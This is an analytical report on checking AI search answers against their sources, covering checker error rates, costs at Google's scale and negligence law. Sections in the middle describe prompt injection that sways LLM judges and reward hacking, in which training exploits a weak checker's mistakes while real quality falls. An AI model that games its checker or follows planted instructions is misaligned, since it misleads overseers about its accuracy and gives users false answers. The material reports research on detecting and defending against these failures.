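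Chandler (2026) reports in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most-cited of 5,380 sources in the Oumi audit of AI Overviews. Overviews cited Facebook in 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones. The gap is too small to show that Facebook caused the errors.

### Fooling the checker itself

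Some wording stays close to the source but changes its meaning. The judges that Leung and colleagues tested missed about one in seven of the subtlest edits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what judges miss. Two LLM judges marked answers against lists of criteria, and the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a judge passed something that three stronger models all rejected. They sorted these mistakes into three kinds, which the examples below adapt to the pages about Eastgate Pool.

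| Mistake | Share of cases | A claim that might wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the whole when only part is right | 36.0% | "The pool had 90,000 visitors and has a new café." The café isn't in the source. |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "The council paid the extra £2 million." Neither page says who paid. |
| Accepting something similar but different | 29.4% | "The pool sold 90,000 tickets." The source counts visitors, and some children swim free. |

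The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Wording that gets past one checker may therefore have a good chance of getting past another.

An LLM judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection. The source is part of the judge's prompt, so a page can include text written to influence the judge. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that planted text succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials on industrial documents, and in 70.4% of those on quality-control inspection. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which tested six fairly small models on legal cases, planted text changed the verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. The models gave the verdict the text called for 73% to 96% of the time, but this is a worse measure of the text's effect because they would often have given that verdict anyway.

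*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that planted text shifted the ratings of most models used as reviewers but had little or no effect on others. None of these papers tested a source-support check, so the attacks' success rates may not apply to one. But the papers show that models often fail to separate the text they are judging from instructions about how to judge it.

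The judge's explanation offers little protection against planted evidence. *ADMIT* (2025) tested such evidence on AI fact-checkers that retrieve documents. Whenever the evidence changed a verdict, the model wrote a justification that fitted the false verdict and showed no sign of the manipulation. If a provider kept these explanations as a record of its care, the record would contain plausible reasons for wrong decisions.

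Still, most people who want to spread a falsehood don't need to fool the checker. If they control the cited page, they can put the false claim there, and the checker will correctly pass it. Prompt injection is more useful when the page has to look innocent to human readers, or when a judge reads several pages together and text on one can affect its verdict on another.

### Training a model to pass the check

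A provider can also use a checker to train the model that writes the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, the checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer can score well because its sources support it or because the checker made a mistake, and training rewards both. The model can therefore learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

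Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how far this goes on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A language model acted as the checker and decided which criteria an answer met:

reward = weight of the criteria judged met / weight of all the criteria

The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with a weak checker and separately with a strong one. The weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models, which was not used in training, on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong checker, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

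After every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the checker had newly counted as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Checker used for training | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
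| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with the weak checker, the panel judged that about two thirds of the newly credited improvements were not real. The checker's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. A provider that watched only its own checker would have missed the decline. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

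Leung and colleagues also warn that if a strict checker rejects many supported claims, a model may learn to hedge or to cite less. It might write "The refit went over budget" instead of "The refit cost £2 million more than planned", because the vaguer sentence contains less to reject. They didn't train a model to test this, however.

Mahmoud and colleagues saw almost the opposite. Their model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. A reward based only on the share of supported claims would have the reverse bias, because a model can raise that share by stating less. That kind of reward therefore risks producing vague answers, even though this experiment didn't produce them.

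A stronger checker didn't make up for a badly chosen target. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Training a model against a checker can also invalidate the checker's measured error rate. Suppose a model writes 100 unsupported claims and the checker passes 14 of them. If training eliminates everything the checker would flag, only those 14 unsupported claims remain. The checker's false acceptance rate has gone from 14% to 100%, but the provider's own reports would show no unsupported claims.

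Repeated rewriting has a milder version of the same effect. Many systems could have the model rewrite a flagged sentence until it passes. If each version of an unsupported claim had an independent 14% chance of passing, 53% of such claims would get through within five attempts. Real rewrites aren't independent, and some would correct the claim, so the true figure is probably lower than 53%, but it would be a mistake to assume it stays at 14%.

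### What each defence leaves open

Search engines can try to keep bad pages from reaching the model. In May 2026, Google added a rule that treats attempts to manipulate its AI responses as spam, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy also bans text that human visitors can't see, which should remove some planted instructions.

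Ranking is least useful in a data void, where there is nothing better to rank above the false page. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing a page about a later contest in Paris. Both champions were invented, so the ranking was between two false claims, and the AI tool she was trying to fool still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then written about his page.

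Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, so a false page on a respected site starts with an advantage. A provider could decline to answer when it finds only weak sources. Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. But declining would also withhold many true facts that appear on only one obscure page, such as a small bakery's opening hours.

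Requiring agreement between independent sources would have stopped Germain's page at first. But the articles debunking it also repeated its claims, and a checker that read only short passages might have counted those articles as supporting it. Other people create false agreement deliberately. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* ("Vance bit Trump and infected him with rabies"), describes a hoax that Reddit users started as an experiment. Fake posts, screenshots and an imitation website helped the story get past AI search tools. To count sources properly, a provider would have to trace each page's information to its origin, which is much harder than counting pages.

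Using several checkers helps if they make different mistakes. In the test by Leung and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 14% of unsupported claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10%. If their errors were independent and a claim had to pass both, only 1.4% of unsupported claims would get through. However, about 34% of supported claims would be rejected, compared with 18% and 20% when each model is used alone. In practice their errors overlap, so more unsupported claims would get through and fewer supported claims would be rejected. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict 93.6% of the time.

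Letting the models discuss the evidence can make their answers less accurate. Hu and colleagues formed teams of three models, all of which saw the misleading sentence, and chose cases so that half the teams started with the right answer. Debate turned 23.7% of the right teams wrong and only 4.7% of the wrong teams right, so the error rate rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. Separate votes might work better than debate. A small entailment model might also resist planted instructions that fool an LLM judge. But adding good checkers would not stop Germain's hot dog claim, because the source supports it.

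Hidden test sets are the best way to detect reward hacking. The provider keeps some labelled claims out of training and uses them to test whether the checker's scores still match the labels. The panel in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues served a similar purpose, and it revealed false progress that the weak checker had rewarded. They also found a warning sign that takes fewer resources and needs no outside judge. It compares the probabilities the model gives to its answers with and without the rubric provided, and it levelled off or reversed when real progress did.

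It would be better to find a bad checker before training starts, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) offers an audit for this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives a checker known biases so that researchers can watch how training exploits them.

A hidden test set goes out of date because newly trained models make mistakes that older answers don't contain. The provider has to keep adding fresh answers and paying people to label them. They also need to record whether each claim is true, not just whether the source supports it. Otherwise the claim about the hot dog champion would be labeled correct, and a checker that flagged it would be marked wrong.

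## What checking would cost a search engine

Under the assumptions below, checking every claim in Google's AI answers would cost about $1.35 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of Google's search revenue. The cost could be a fifth of that or forty times as much, depending mostly on which model does the checking. Checking would also delay answers and flag many correct statements, and losing those statements may well be a bigger drawback than the expense.

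### The formula and its inputs

AI companies charge by the token, so the yearly cost is:

yearly cost = searches × share with an AI answer × claims per answer × tokens per check × price per token − savings from reusing results

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Searches a year | 5 trillion |
| Share with an AI answer | 30% |
| Claims per answer | 6 |
| Tokens per check | 1,500 |
| Price | $0.10 per million tokens |
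| Savings from reuse | None |

Checking one answer takes 6 × 1,500 = 9,000 tokens, which cost $0.0009. Google would write 1.5 trillion answers a year at this rate, so checking them all would cost $1.35 billion a year. Doubling any one of the inputs would double that total.

Google reports over five trillion searches a year and says the number is still growing. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* converts this to about 158,500 a second, so the checker would have to handle about 285,000 claims a second. Five trillion is probably too low by now, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

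**Share of searches with an AI answer.** Estimates vary widely. Pew Research Center found an AI summary on 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives July 2026 figures of 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush, two web analytics firms. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) cites just over 20% for AI Overviews and found that only another 0.34% of searches reached AI Mode, Google's conversational search, in early 2026. The assumed 30% is a compromise between these estimates. At 48%, the bill would be $2.16 billion.

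The cost of checking depends on the number of claims per answer. The median summary in Pew's study had 67 words, enough for about six short claims, but the overviews that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 claims each. Their overviews may have been longer, or their method may have split the text into smaller claims. With 13 claims per answer and overviews on 48% of searches, the cost rises to $4.7 billion.

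About 1,500 tokens per check is enough for the instructions, the claim and an excerpt of some 1,000 words. Pew found that 88% of summaries cited at least three sources, and reading a similar excerpt from three pages for every claim would nearly triple the cost. If all six claims cite the same page, however, the checker can store the text after reading it once. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists stored text at 5% of the normal price, so if 1,400 of the 1,500 tokens are the same each time, the cost falls by about three quarters.

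**Price per token.** The assumed $0.10 is realistic for an openly available model. *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists prices from $0.063 to $0.14 for a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists $0.02 to $0.07 for one from Nvidia.

Google would run the checker on its own machines, so its cost per token should be below a list price that includes another company's profit. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, however, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described the company as "supply constrained" in meeting demand for its models. Chips used to check search answers can't serve paying customers, so the list price may be closer to the true cost than it seems.

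The formula counts only the text the checker reads. A one-word verdict adds almost nothing to the cost, but an explanation can add a lot. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite API Pricing Calculator* (2026) lists prices of $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. At those prices, a 100-token explanation makes a check 56% more expensive. A provider would pay that extra amount on every check if it wanted a written reason for each verdict, perhaps to show a court later.

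Google could save money by checking one answer to a common question, storing it and showing it to everyone who asks. If half of all answers came from storage, the cost of checking would halve. But if the system writes a new overview for each search, the wording may change and the earlier check may no longer apply. Google would also have to repeat the check when a cited page changed, because the stored result could be out of date.

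### Cheaper and more expensive checkers

The next table changes only the price. The last column is for a provider that checks only answers about health, money and named people, assumed to be 15% of the total. The price for a small dedicated checker is also an assumption, set at the lowest price listed for Nvidia's model.

| Checker | Price per million tokens | Cost per answer | All AI answers, per year | Sensitive answers only, per year |
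|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dedicated checker | $0.02 | $0.0002 | $0.27 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Illustrative case | $0.10 | $0.0009 | $1.35 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.0027 | $4.05 billion | $0.61 billion |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 2027 | $1.50 | $0.0135 | $20.25 billion | $3.04 billion |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $0.0360 | $54 billion | $8.10 billion |

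Cost gaps this large are normal. Among the eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested, the highest price was 49 times the lowest, and Ding and colleagues found that an LLM judge cost about 100 times as much as the simpler scorers.

The most expensive judge is hard to justify, since Leung and colleagues found no clear difference in overall accuracy on factual support. But the cheapest of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B, rejected 47% of supported claims, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cost about 1.8 times as much and rejected 19%. Gemini is probably worth the extra money for a search engine that deletes whatever the checker flags.

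Prices can also rise. Willison notes in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that Google priced that model at six times the rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The introductory price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, $0.75 per million tokens, doubles on 1 January 2027.

Checking only sensitive answers cuts the bill by 85% in this example. Sorting the answers costs very little, since reading 100 tokens of each at $0.02 per million tokens would cost $3 million a year. A checker's flags are also right more often on health answers, where unsupported claims are more common.

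A harmless-looking question can have a dangerous answer. A shopping query such as "What does Hall's Bakery sell?" may produce an answer that includes a claim about nuts, and a question about a football match may produce a false claim about a player's criminal record. The provider would therefore do better to sort the claims in the answer than to sort the questions.

### Compared with writing the answer

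In its remarks to investors, Google has described the cost of its AI answers in percentages, without giving an amount. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Google had cut the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. In July he added that AI Mode responses cost less than at any time since launch.

List prices allow a rough estimate. Search Engine Roundtable reported in September 2026 that AI Mode was using Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the model's December prices of $0.75 per million tokens read and $3.75 per million written, generating a 150-token answer from 5,000 tokens of web pages would cost about $0.0043. The $0.0009 check would add 21% to that. If the check adds the same percentage to Google's real costs, it would use up about half of the 30% saving.

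If Gemini 3.8 Flash also did the checking, six checks would cost $0.0068, more than the answer itself, because the model reads the pages once to write the answer but reads source text six times to check it claim by claim. Checking is cheap only if the provider uses a cheaper model or avoids the repeated reading.

Checking all the claims together would avoid the repeated reading, but at the risk of missing single wrong details.

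Alphabet could afford the illustrative bill. Xinhua reports $63.35 billion in revenue from search and related products for the third quarter of 2026, and $40.58 billion in operating income for the whole company. A quarter's worth of checking would cost $338 million, or 0.5% of that revenue and 0.8% of that income. Google earns about five cents per search on average, so a $0.0009 check takes less than 2% of it. (Searches with AI answers may earn less than the average, since many people who want information aren't looking to buy anything.)

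Alphabet's capital spending is larger still. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it reached $51.4 billion in the same quarter, and that the company needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan. A year of checking would cost as much as two and a half days of the third quarter's capital spending. But that spending had already pushed free cash flow below zero, so even small additions would compete with other uses of the money. With Gemini 4 Argon as the judge, checking would cost a third of operating income, which no company would accept for a feature that earns nothing directly.

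### Delay

Users notice an extra half-second of delay, whatever the check costs. Google Cloud sells a grounding check that is designed to respond in less time than that. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a general model, starts its reply after 0.34 seconds with the fastest provider. The cheapest provider takes 3.7 seconds, so a search engine that needs quick checks may not be able to get the $0.02 price.

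The checker can handle all the claims at once, in which case the delay is as long as the slowest check. Answers with more claims are more likely to include a slow check. If 1% of checks are slow, about 6% of six-claim answers and 12% of 13-claim answers will have to wait for one.

Google cares about speed. Pichai said that it had cut the delay in showing search results by more than 35% over five years, even while adding AI features. But only the AI answer would have to wait for the check. Google could show the ordinary links at once, which should make a half-second delay to the answer easier to tolerate.

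There are three times at which a provider could run the check.

If a search engine checks answers before displaying them, users never see a claim that the checker has flagged, but everyone has to wait for the check, including people whose answers had nothing wrong with them.

Checking during display means checking each sentence while the model writes the next one. This works well for a long research report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* gives that model's speed as 350 tokens a second, so a 3,000-word report would take about 11 seconds to write, and the checks could run almost entirely within that time. It helps much less with an ordinary overview of 67 words, which the model would write in about a quarter of a second, less time than a single check takes. The system could show each sentence immediately and remove it if it fails the check, but by then the user may have read it.

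The provider can check a sample of answers after displaying them, which adds no delay and costs almost nothing. It would need to check about 13,800 claims to estimate a 10% rate of unsupported claims to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. Checking that sample would cost about $40 even with Gemini 4 Argon, because Google charges half price for work that can wait. The estimated rate would still include the judge's errors, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

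A provider can check a sample of its answers to estimate how often they go wrong, but this doesn't protect the customer with the nut allergy. For popular questions, the provider can compromise by checking a stored answer after the first few people have seen it and correcting it for everyone else.

### Good claims lost

Suppose an answer has eight claims, all supported, and the checker wrongly rejects 20% of supported claims. If its errors are independent, the chance that all eight pass is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times:

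chance of at least one flag = 1 − 0.8⁸ = 1 − 0.17 = 83%

So five out of six faultless answers would get at least one flag. With 13 claims, the figure is 95%. To flag no more than 10% of faultless eight-claim answers, the checker would need a false rejection rate of at most 1.3%. All the judges that Leung and colleagues tested had rates of 18% or more.

In practice, errors tend to cluster. If a page fails to load, the checker may reject every claim that cites it. More answers would then have no flags, while others would lose several claims. On average, answers would still lose one supported claim in five.

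The illustrative case covers nine trillion claims a year. If 11% are unsupported and the checker catches 90% of those, it would flag about 0.9 trillion unsupported claims, at a computing cost of about 0.15 cents each. It would also flag 1.6 trillion supported claims.

### What to do with a flagged claim

Deleting a flagged claim is the simplest response and needs no extra computing, but it can damage the rest of the answer. For example, an answer might say, "Children under 16 swim free at Eastgate Pool. They must live in the borough." If the checker wrongly flags the second sentence and the provider deletes it, the first becomes misleading.

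Rewriting flagged claims keeps more of the answer but costs more than the check itself. In the illustrative case, the checker flags an average of 1.7 claims per six-claim answer. If Gemini 3.8 Flash rereads 1,500 tokens of instructions and source text for each flagged claim, writes a 20-token replacement and sends it back to the checker, this adds about $0.0022 per answer at December's prices, or $3.4 billion a year. That is two and a half times the cost of the original checks. Nearly two thirds of that money would be spent rewriting claims that were already supported. Each rewrite also adds a delay and another chance that the checker will miss an unsupported claim.

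A label, such as "not found in the source", lets the reader decide. Some evidence suggests that people respond to signs of doubt. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz describes an experiment by Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in which people saw trivia questions with only the beginning of a response. About 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when the opening words expressed uncertainty, and nearly 90% trusted the response when the words expressed certainty.

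That is a large effect, but it may not carry over to labels. The participants never saw an answer, and the doubt was in the wording of the response. A small grey note beside a complete, fluent sentence could easily have less influence. If most faultless answers carry a label, people may learn to ignore it. Some will also assume that anything without a label is true, which would have made Thomas Germain's false hot dog title more believable.

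Withholding the whole answer gives the strongest protection but also loses the most good content. If one flag were enough to withhold an answer, a search engine would withhold 83% of faultless eight-claim answers. Requiring three flags would reduce this to 20%, and requiring four to 6%, but an answer with a single unsupported claim about nuts would then usually stay on the page. A search engine that withholds an answer can still show its links, whereas a chatbot may have nothing else to show.

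The best response therefore depends on how much harm a wrong claim could cause. It is worth deleting a flagged drug dose, or even withholding the whole answer, because a wrong dose could injure someone. A flagged opening date for a swimming pool probably needs only a label.

### Smaller providers

The cost of the check itself is proportional to the number of answers, so it isn't especially hard on small companies. Checking a million chatbot answers a month at $0.0009 each would cost $900. Searching the web costs far more. Google Cloud charges $14 per 1,000 search queries after the first 5,000 each month, so a million answers would cost about $13,900 at one query per answer. If a system turns a question into several searches, the company pays for each one.

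Getting the source text is a bigger problem. Google already has copies of the pages in its index, but a developer who uses Google's search service receives links and would have to fetch each page to check the answer against it. Some pages will be behind paywalls, some sites will block the request, and fetching the rest will add to the delay. Small providers also see fewer repeated questions, so they save less by reusing results.

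Human labelling has a fixed cost, so it is a greater burden for a small provider. Suppose two people each label the same 1,000 claims and spend three minutes on each claim. That takes 100 hours, or $4,000 at $40 an hour. The expense would be negligible for Google, but for the small chatbot it equals more than four months of automated checks. The provider would have to repeat the work as its product changed, and a medical chatbot would need labellers who charge much more than $40 an hour.

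## How negligence law would judge the safeguard

In a negligence case, a court would judge a source-support check mostly by whether it costs less than the harm it would prevent. But the court would make that comparison only if the provider owed the injured person a duty of care. Whether providers owe such a duty for AI answers is still unsettled, and in the United States Section 230 and the First Amendment complicate the question further.

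### Duty to people who rely on an answer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce finished its legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but one of England's most senior judges, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the Taskforce, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that courts will find it persuasive.

An AI system isn't a legal person and nobody can sue it, so when a chatbot makes a false statement, the Taskforce first asks whose statement it was. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will generally be responsible, as Air Canada was in the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada. According to Slaughter and May, someone who passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. If Hall's Bakery ran a chatbot that wrote that the loaves contain no nuts, the bakery would therefore be more likely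 to be responsible than a search engine that showed the same sentence under an AI label.

A&O Shearman notes that even with the label, the provider may still imply something about how it developed or tested the tool. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* argues that the scope of the duty depends heavily on how the provider describes its product, so a product described as an "intelligent assistant" might have to match the level of a human secretary. A provider that advertised its answers as checked against their sources would invite people to rely on the check.

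The Taskforce also thinks a developer that has released updates to address risks is more likely to have assumed a duty. Adding a safeguard could therefore help create the duty under which a court would judge that safeguard. A&O Shearman doubts this will deter many companies, because withholding a safety update could itself be a breach and would leave more people injured.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm when an AI acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A company whose search engine shows AI answers to nearly all health questions could hardly argue that people acting on those answers was unforeseeable.

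American courts have not adopted a general duty for AI companies, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports. Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991) may be an important precedent. Two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that a reference book had identified as safe, and they argued that the publisher should have verified the book. MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, partly because the threat of liability could inhibit people who want to share ideas.

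The law professor Jane Bambauer considers which precedents fit AI in *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), an essay whose introduction appears in Reason's *Journal of Free Speech Law*. She concentrates on duty because a claim without one fails early, even if the claimant could prove carelessness, causation and loss. She thinks existing rules could be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on the analogies courts draw. A publisher owes very little care to strangers who read its books, far less than a professional adviser owes a client. In a university summary of the essay, also titled *Negligent AI Speech*, James quotes her conclusion that courts should probably start by treating AI output like Google search results or mass media products.

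That presumption works well for the claim that Hall's rye loaf contains no wheat, which a newspaper wrote and the search engine passed on, but less well for the claim about nuts. A reader who can't sue a book's publisher may still be able to sue its author, but an unsupported claim has no author outside the AI company. The court in Winter also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It suggested that software that doesn't work as designed might also count as a product. A one-line answer about what is in a loaf seems closer to a chart than to a book of ideas. Ayres and Balkin (2024) support a similar approach, in which courts hold AI programs to objective standards, including a duty to make a program reasonably safe in ordinary use.

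### People whom the answer describes

A false answer can also injure someone who never reads it, usually by damaging their reputation. In American defamation law, a private individual generally has to prove at least negligence. A public official or public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is much harder. Evidence that a provider skipped a cheap check would therefore mainly help private individuals, though their claims can still fail on other grounds. In Walters v. OpenAI, which Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* summarizes, OpenAI won partly because the user knew that ChatGPT might make things up.

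Defamation claimants in England don't have to prove carelessness, so a check is much less useful as a defence than in negligence. The Taskforce suggests that someone is a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication, and that this is more likely if they deliberately use AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. A company that provides AI search summaries seems to fit that description. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, adds that several common defences won't be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed.

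### Purely financial loss

If an AI answer wrongly reports that Hall's bakery has closed, Hall's would struggle to show the special relationship that English law requires for claims of purely financial loss, since it may never have dealt with the search engine. A&O Shearman notes that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty to an indeterminate class of people, which fairly describes everyone who might use or appear in a search engine.

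Most American states have a comparable limit, called the economic loss rule. One exception is negligent misrepresentation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their transactions may have to compensate them, but only if they belong to the limited group it meant to guide. A summary written for whoever types the question doesn't fit this exception as easily as an accountant's report for a particular lender.

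Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would extend the duty to some economic and emotional injuries when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Inventing a fraud conviction might qualify, but falsely reporting that a bakery had closed probably wouldn't. Under the present rules, then, in many cases of ordinary search error, courts would never consider whether the provider should have run a check.

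### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect a service that contributed materially to creating the content, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, this distinction narrows the immunity in AI cases. In a review for JOTWELL, an online journal about legal scholarship, Harvard tort scholar John Goldberg also predicts that Section 230 usually won't help AI companies.

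Liability may depend heavily on the system's design. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) analyses several designs, including tools that only quote and tools that retrieve documents. A tool that only quotes other people's pages has a stronger claim to immunity than one that writes its own answers. A retrieval-grounded answer falls in between, because its facts may come from a page while the model writes the sentences.

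The search engine has at least an argument for immunity for the false bakery claim about wheat, because the newspaper provided that information. It lacks that argument for the claim about nuts, which nobody else provided. Section 230 therefore gives the weakest protection for the claims that a source-support check can catch. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) proposes writing a similar distinction into law. A company would lose immunity only if several conditions were met, including that the claim traces to no source and that the company ignored notice of it.

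The First Amendment question is whether AI output is protected speech. Salib (2024) argues that it isn't, because nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model produces text. The model has no rights, and its creators and users may never have thought of what it produces, let alone endorsed it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) replies that courts have protected many kinds of disturbing speech and that "we protect speech precisely because it is powerful." Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks the output is probably protected but still subject to defamation law, like anything a person writes.

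Courts haven't settled whether chatbot output counts as speech. Bambauer reports in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that the judge in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager's suicide, declined to treat it as speech "at this stage in the litigation". If Volokh is right, a private person could still sue over a careless libel. A customer with a nut allergy would have a less certain claim, because Winter limited liability for physical injury partly to protect free expression.

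### The Hand formula

Assuming that the provider does owe a duty, the best-known American test of carelessness comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

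B < P × L

Almost no precaution removes a whole risk, so economists usually apply the formula at the margin. They compare the extra cost of one more precaution with the extra harm it would prevent. For a checker that catches a share c of harmful unsupported claims, the test becomes:

cost of the check < c × P × L

Here P is the chance that an answer would cause harm through an unsupported claim. In the illustrative case, checking costs $900 in computing per million answers. Suppose one answer in a million would cause $1,000 of harm without the check, and the checker catches 90% of harmful unsupported claims. The check then prevents 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 of harm per million answers, which equals its computing cost.

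At Google's scale of 1.5 trillion AI answers a year, a threshold of one harmful answer in a million means 1.5 million harmful answers and $1.5 billion of harm. Researchers have mostly measured how often AI answers are wrong or unsupported, not how much damage the errors do, so any figure for P × L is largely guesswork. Harm caused by a false source doesn't count, because the check wouldn't prevent it.

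The marginal form also helps a provider that chose a cheaper checker. Using Gemini 4 Argon instead would cost $36,000 per million answers, or $35,100 more. If it caught 95% of harmful claims instead of 90%, the extra cost would be worthwhile only when unsupported claims were causing at least $702,000 of harm per million answers ($35,100 / 0.05). A provider could therefore be careless to have no check but reasonable to refuse the most expensive one.

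Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly. American judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, and English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. The numbers are useful mainly for finding which assumption determines the result, and here that assumption isn't the price of computing.

### Adding the claims that the check wrongly removes

The burden of a precaution includes anything it makes worse. A million answers with six claims each contain six million claims. If 11% of those claims are unsupported and the checker wrongly rejects 20% of the supported ones, a provider that deletes every flagged claim loses about 1.07 million supported claims. The next table shows how the break-even point changes with the value of each supported claim lost.

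| Value of a supported claim | Loss from wrong deletions, per million answers | Total burden | Harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.1 cents | $1,068 | $1,968 | $2,187 |
| 1 cent | $10,680 | $11,580 | $12,867 |
| 10 cents | $106,800 | $107,700 | $119,667 |

If each wrongly deleted claim costs one cent, wrong deletions cost nearly 12 times as much as the computing. If a typical injury costs $20,000, the check would need to prevent one such injury in every 1.6 million answers to justify its total cost. Across all of Google's AI answers, that would be almost a million injuries a year, which seems implausible if most of the answers are about things like football scores and opening hours.

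The table leaves out unsupported claims that were true, such as the one about the bakery's car park. It also leaves out delay. Half a second on each of a million answers adds up to 139 hours of waiting, worth about $2,800 at $20 an hour, though people who can read the ordinary links while they wait lose less.

The case for checking is stronger for health answers. If 43% of their claims are unsupported, fewer supported claims are at risk, and the break-even point at one cent per claim falls to $8,600 per million answers. The chance of injury is presumably also far higher than for celebrity news. A court could sensibly find that a provider should have checked its medical answers but had no obligation to check the rest.

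Labeling doubtful claims instead of deleting them also lowers the break-even point. Suppose a label costs the reader a tenth as much as a deletion, or 0.1 cents per supported claim, but half of readers ignore it, so the check prevents 45% of the harm. The break-even point is then $1,968 / 0.45 = $4,373, about a third of the figure for deletion. A claimant would therefore do better to argue that the provider should have labeled doubtful claims than that it should have deleted them.

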